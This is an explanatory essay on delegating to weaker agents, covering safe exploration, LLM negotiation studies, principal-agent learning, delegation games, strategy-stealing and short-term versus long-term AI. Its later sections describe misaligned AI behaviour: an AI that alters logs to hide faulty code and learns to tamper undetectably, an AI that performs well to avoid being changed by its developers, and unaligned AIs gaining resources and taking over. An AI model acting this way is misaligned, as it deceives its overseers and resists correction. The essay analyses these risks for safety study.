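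A weak mentor can also serve as a safe fallback without lowering the benchmark. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a cautious policy obtained from old data or a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, sets a limit on harm. Before each action, it adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the cautious policy takes over after that action. The agent may act only if the total is below the limit. For example, ignoring discounting, if the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 6, the agent may act if the estimate is 3 but must hand over to the cautious policy if it is 4.

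The agent plans in a learned model where each handover to the cautious policy ends the run and gives a reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers only where it can do better by itself. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode, and they bound its regret against the best policy that does so. The proof assumes resets between episodes and fairly smooth dynamics. They also tested the agent on real hardware.

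| Agent | Benchmark | What the mentor must do | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Best policy | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | No |
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor | Follow a learnable policy that carries over to similar states | No |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Best mentor, from the agent's own history | Avoid catastrophes, for the safety result to be useful | No |
| Wendl and colleagues | Best policy within the harm budget | Stay within the budget | Yes |

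Kosoy's agent can eventually do far better than its mentor because it learns from the mentor only which actions are safe, and works out for itself which are best. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's choices, so it cannot discover that the mentor is mediocre. If the mentor always pulls machine B, that agent learns to pull B and has zero regret.

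## Whether a weaker agent can pursue another's objectives in the short run

A mentor usually knows more than the agent it helps, but in ordinary delegation the agent is often less capable than its principal (the person or organization whose objectives it should pursue) or than the other agents it has to deal with. The agent may then earn less over the run than a better agent would have. Even if it earns nearly as much, its work may not protect what the principal wants in the long run.

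### The price of a weaker negotiator

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured the immediate loss by having language models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. One model acted for a buyer with a fixed budget, and another acted for a seller and knew the wholesale cost. With DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, on both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6 percent. Replacing one side with a weaker model changed the price as follows:

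| Weaker model | As buyer, paid | As seller, received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

These are percentages of the price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. The average price cut for the three models is 9.5 percent, which would remove almost half the profit of a seller whose goods cost 80 percent of the price.

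The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations in which every pair of models reached a deal, and it leaves out more basic failures by the agent. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its user's budget about 12 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents paid more than the list price, often after revealing a large budget that the seller then used as its starting point.

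Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar test with people's own belongings. Claude models bought and sold on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was around an eighth of the average price, which was about $20.

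The participants did not notice, and they rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

In both tests, the weaker agent did most of what its principal wanted, with a moderate loss. But a principal who cannot see what a better agent would have achieved has no reason to replace the weaker one.

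### Steering an agent that is still learning

A negotiator in a single deal has little time to learn. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) studies a principal and an agent who interact for T rounds while the agent learns from experience. In each round, the principal sends a signal, such as a recommendation, and makes a decision, such as how much to pay for each result. The agent chooses an action. It has its own rewards, so the principal can influence it only through incentives and information.

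The benchmark, U\*, is the most the principal could get per round if it committed to a strategy in advance and the agent always responded perfectly. In the repeated version, the principal doesn't commit to a strategy, but it knows both parties' rewards and something about how the agent learns.

Lin and Chen's bounds depend on two measures of the agent's performance. Its regret, Reg(T), compares its total reward with that of the best fixed rule for responding to signals. Its swap regret, SReg(T), also compares it with rules such as "whenever you chose A after this signal, choose B instead", so low swap regret is harder to achieve. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds on the principal's average reward are:

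low regret: the principal can get at least U\* − order √(Reg(T)/T)
low swap regret: the principal can get at most U\* + order SReg(T)/T

If both regrets grow like √T, the possible loss after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 and the possible gain about 0.01, ignoring constants. After a million rounds, they are about 0.03 and 0.001.

The principal's loss can be larger than the agent's own regret because a mistake may matter much more to the principal. Suppose the agent takes an action that is worse for itself by 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds, so it loses an average of 0.01 per round. If the principal loses its whole reward of 1 in each of those rounds, its average loss is 0.1 per round.

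A principal can limit such mistakes by making the right action clearly better for the agent. If the margin is c and the agent's average regret is δ, the agent can choose wrongly in at most a fraction δ/c of the rounds. But a larger margin lowers the principal's payoff, say by c per round. The total loss, c + δ/c, is smallest when c = √δ, which explains the square root. Lin and Chen prove that no strategy can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case.

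The loss also depends on how much the agent has to learn. Known algorithms have regret of order (number of actions) × √(number of signals × T). With ten actions and ten signals, the possible loss is still 0.56 after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.1 only after about ten million.

An agent with low regret but high swap regret may be easy to exploit. Some learners nearly always choose the action with the best average record, counting old results as much as new ones. A principal can make an action rewarding at first, then exploit the agent while that action's average remains high. Lin and Chen give an example in which the principal earns substantially more than U\* from such a learner, at the learner's expense.

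### Giving one's own agent the wrong goal

So far, a better agent has meant one with lower regret. But when other agents are learning too, a principal can sometimes do better by giving a low-regret agent false information about what the principal wants. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, give an example with two users, whose agents play a simple game over and over. The first user's true payoffs are:

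| First agent's action | If the other agent plays left | If the other agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is better by 1 whatever the other agent does. An honestly instructed agent therefore learns to play bottom, the other agent learns that left is its best reply, and the first user gets 2.

If the first user instead reports that top-left is worth 5, the agents' average behavior settles into a different pattern, with the first agent playing top half the time and the other agent playing right three-quarters of the time. Under the true payoffs, the first user then gets 3 per round. Exaggerating further raises this toward 3.5.

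The honest agent falls short because it takes the other agent's behavior as given. It has almost no regret, because bottom was the better reply to every action the other agent took. The user understands that the other agent would behave differently if it expected top.

If both users misreport, they can also both end up worse off. In another example, two firms each have a production cost of 0.5 per unit and let agents choose how much to produce. If both report honestly, each earns about 0.028. If one firm instead reports a cost of 0.375, its agent produces more, the competitor's agent produces less in response, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 0.031. When both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports a cost of 0.4 and earns 0.02.

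Kolumbus and Nisan's theory describes average behavior as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Over a short run, the other agent may not have adapted yet, so misreporting could hurt the user without bringing the benefit. The framework allows any number of rounds, and one can simulate a particular run to see whether this happens.

### Separating poor alignment from poor ability

When an agent gets a bad result, its principal may not know whether it wanted the wrong thing or was just bad at getting the right one. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define separate measures for these problems. In their model, several principals each have one agent, and only the agents act. Each measure runs from 0 to 1:

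- Individual alignment is 1 if an agent has the same preferences as its principal and 0 if it has the opposite ones.
- Individual capability is the share of the available gain that an agent gets, given what the others do. An agent that could get anything from 2 to 10 and gets 8 has a capability of 0.75.
- Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents manage to improve on purely self-interested play.

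In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a highway and a beach road. To each car and its passengers, the highway is worth 6 and the beach road 2, but if both cars pick the same road, congestion reduces its value by 3 on the highway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the highway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the beach road instead, the average would be 4. Both agents are perfectly aligned with their passengers and make no mistakes, but the passengers still lose an average of 1 because the cars don't cooperate.

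A less capable car can even help here. If one car takes the beach road by mistake, its passenger loses 1 and the other passenger gains 3. Each car could independently make this mistake on up to 40 percent of trips before the average fell below 3.

Sourbut and colleagues prove a general bound on how far the principals' average reward falls short of the best possible:

loss ≤ misalignment + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + remainder

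The misalignment term is proportional to how far each agent's preferences differ from its principal's, much like the bound for an agent with slightly wrong rewards. The number w\* is the agents' best possible average reward. The numbers w₀ and w_ε are their average rewards in the worst stable outcome of self-interested play, w₀ if they make no mistakes and w_ε if they make mistakes of the size their capabilities allow. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the agents' reward scale into the principals'. The remainder allows for agents whose scales give some principals too much weight.

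For the cars, w\* is 4 and w₀ is 3, and w_ε is also 3 if mistakes are rare. The loss is therefore at most 1 − CC, where CC is the cars' collective capability. If CC is 0.5, they lose at most 0.5.

Sourbut and colleagues prove, however, that for any error size, there are games in which perfect agents get the ideal result but agents that make errors of that size can get almost the worst. One reason is that mistakes compound across agents, as they do across the steps of a task. If a project succeeds only when all 100 agents do their part, and each is 99 percent reliable, it succeeds 37 percent of the time.

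Sourbut and colleagues ran experiments on random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average reward rose as each measure increased. The researchers conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, partly because collective alignment limits how much the principals can get even when everything else is ideal. They also attribute this ranking to how easy coordination is in such small games, so it may not hold in larger ones. The overall pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the bound became looser.

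They also tried to estimate the measures from observed outcomes, and found capability much harder than alignment. Measuring alignment requires knowing only how the agent and principal value the same outcomes, but measuring capability also requires knowing what the agent could have achieved. Participants in Anthropic's marketplace could not see this either.

### Resources now, goals later

The delegation model covers a single round, so it cannot show what happens to a principal's long-run aims. The agent may not need to understand those aims at all. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers whether an agent can serve any long-run goal by gaining flexible influence, meaning money and other resources that their owner can later decide how to use. Two people who want opposite things for the year 3000 could give their agents the same instructions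 today: acquire resources, and keep me in control of them.

Christiano's argument builds on an earlier one by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest, divided into 99 groups with as many resources each as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each ends up with as much influence, and humans keep 99 percent. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can use an analogous one to gain as much.

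Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is a good enough approximation for many purposes, and lists eleven ways it could fail:

| What could go wrong | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AIs but not aligned ones | The most important failure |
| Later generations have different values | Important in the past, but less worrying now |
| Institutions pursue agendas of their own | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
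| Humans need a livable environment, and an AI can threaten it | Could put humans at a disadvantage |
| Others manipulate the people whose wishes an AI follows | Possibly worse, since avoiding contact with other people is costly |
| Some values are easier to persuade people of than others | More important than the two threats above |
| A minority threatens destruction unless it gets a larger share | Could be serious |
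| Reckless agents take risks that others avoid | Probably minor |
| AIs with simple goals cooperate more easily than humans do | Probably minor |
| Influence runs partly through simulated civilizations | Unclear, with no obvious effect on the argument |
| Humans also want things other than long-run influence | Probably minor |

If an AI starts with 1 percent of resources and invests all of it in the future, while humans invest a tenth of theirs, the AI invests 1 unit and humans invest 9.9. The AI's share then rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage.

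### Copying a stronger rival

The symmetry argument assumes that each group is as effective as the AI. A weaker agent might still keep up with its rivals by copying them. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, analyze a rule that copies whichever action earned the most in the previous round. They prove that in many symmetric two-player games, even a very clever opponent can hardly beat this rule. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) sets a precise standard for such rules, requiring that the imitator fall behind over the whole game by no more than the largest possible payoff difference in one round.

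In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against a player who always defects, an imitator that starts by cooperating falls 5 points behind in the first round. It then copies the defection and falls no further behind.

Rock-paper-scissors is the exception, because an opponent who knows that the imitator will copy the last winning move can beat it in every round, so the imitator's loss grows linearly. For a closely related rule, *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) reports that the rule is unbeatable exactly when the game contains no generalized version of rock-paper-scissors.

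These theorems only partly support strategy-stealing. "Unbeatable" means that the imitator keeps up with its opponent, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players then get 1 per round when they could have had 3. The imitator also has to see what its opponent did and be able to do the same. The 2025 paper notes that if every agent imitates, none can adapt to a new environment.

Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, objected that humans may be unable to steal a complex or subtle strategy because they can't understand it. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences might also respect the user's mistakes, which rivals could exploit. Christiano replied that the AI should serve what its user would want on reflection, and that it would use everything an unaligned AI knows to judge which resources are useful. This reply answers the objection only if developers can build an aligned AI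 with the same knowledge, so it does not help a principal whose agent is weaker.

### A small disadvantage over a long time

How much such a principal loses depends on whether the disadvantage compounds. If a weaker agent loses a tenth of the humans' resources once, their share falls from 99 percent to 98.9 percent. But suppose the agent earns a slightly lower return every year and reinvests it. If human resources grow by 5 percent a year, a rival that starts with 1 percent of the total ends up with these shares:

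| Rival's yearly growth | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 6% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 54% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 51% | almost 100% |

Over ten years, a principal could hardly tell these cases apart. So an agent that does nearly as well as its rivals over any period the principal can observe may still lose almost everything in the end. The outcome is better if the gap closes, if growth stops early, or if the majority acts together. Christiano points out that a large coalition can prevent a minority from doing something harmful without having to match its strategy.

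### Short-term systems against long-term planners

Some skeptics of AI takeover argue that people assisted by AIs with only short-term goals could compete with an AI that has long-term plans. A goal is short-term in their sense if people can judge its result on its own merits, as they can with a piece of software or the design of a bridge. Running a company or a country requires long-term goals, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until its results are known. On this view, the right comparison is between an AI-run firm and a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, not between an AI and unaided humans.

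The main argument is that the world is chaotic, which limits how much a better planner can gain from looking further ahead. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, making the measurements 1,000 times as precise extends the forecast by only about ten days. Beyond that point, simple rules of thumb do as well as any model, so the most elaborate plans bring little benefit.

The skeptics also cite test scores from the Swedish army, which show that chief executives do not generally come from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability. This is weak evidence, because executives also need experience, social skills and luck, and people selected for several traits are rarely the most extreme in any one of them.

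Critics accept much of the point about chaos, but doubt that it protects anyone. An AI that gains nothing from long plans can still use short ones, such as breaking into computer networks. Some of the distant future is also predictable, since resources and technology can keep accumulating even when nobody can forecast particular events. The rival in the growth table never has to look more than a year ahead, and it wins because it does slightly better every year. The skeptics' case therefore depends on the humans' short-term systems being as good as their rival's and continuing to work for them.

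The critics' most serious doubts concern this last condition. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and rewards it for how well the code seems to work in its first hour of use. This also rewards code that hides its faults, for example by altering logs. If the company discovers the tampering months later and trains against it, the AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. The second lesson requires caring about what happens long after the task is over, so training for short-term results could produce an agent with long-term goals.

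An AI might also acquire a long-term goal by accident during training. It would then have a reason to do every short-term task well, because poor performance would lead its developers to change it. Its record would look the same as that of an agent with only short-term goals.

The skeptics reply that a company using a dishonest AI suffers much of the harm itself, as it would with a dishonest employee, and so has a strong reason to fix the problem. They would split the work among separate systems, each with a simple measure of success, and use AI to strengthen computer security. The critics agree that this could at least delay trouble, but they compare it to people without technical expertise supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good today. Such supervision could work while the gap in expertise is small, but nobody knows how large a gap it could withstand.

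### Checking the next step

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith makes a more limited case for short-term systems: much of the work that would make AI safer, such as finding bugs, running brief experiments, testing security and writing research papers, does not seem to require an agent with long-term goals. Current agents can finish some well-specified tasks that take a person about a week, so such work need not be trivial.

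Carlsmith argues that a short-term agent can also help with a long-term goal that its principal could not reach alone. In his example, a user wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan and then each next step, and cares only about the reward for its current proposal. If the user can recognize a good step even when they couldn't think of it themselves, the AI's best way to get its reward is to propose steps that actually lead to the billion dollars.

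How well the user checks each step determines how long a plan can be. Suppose a tenth of the proposed steps are bad and the user catches nine in ten of those. About 1.1 percent of the accepted steps are then bad, so a plan of 12 monthly steps avoids every bad one 88 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent without checks. With checks, a plan of 52 weekly steps does so only 56 percent of the time. These figures assume that errors are random, but an AI rewarded for approval has an incentive to find bad steps that the user cannot recognize.

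Carlsmith notes that such a failure would produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed to help the AI take over. This would still be a failure for the principal, but a less dangerous one.

Carlsmith lists several reasons one might remain pessimistic. The most important tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may be unable to control whether an AI's goals are short-term. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. And step-by-step checking may be less competitive than training an AI to pursue the distant goal directly. He thinks people may well train long-term agents anyway, since a company that wants to maximize next year's profit has an obvious reason to want an AI that aims at it.
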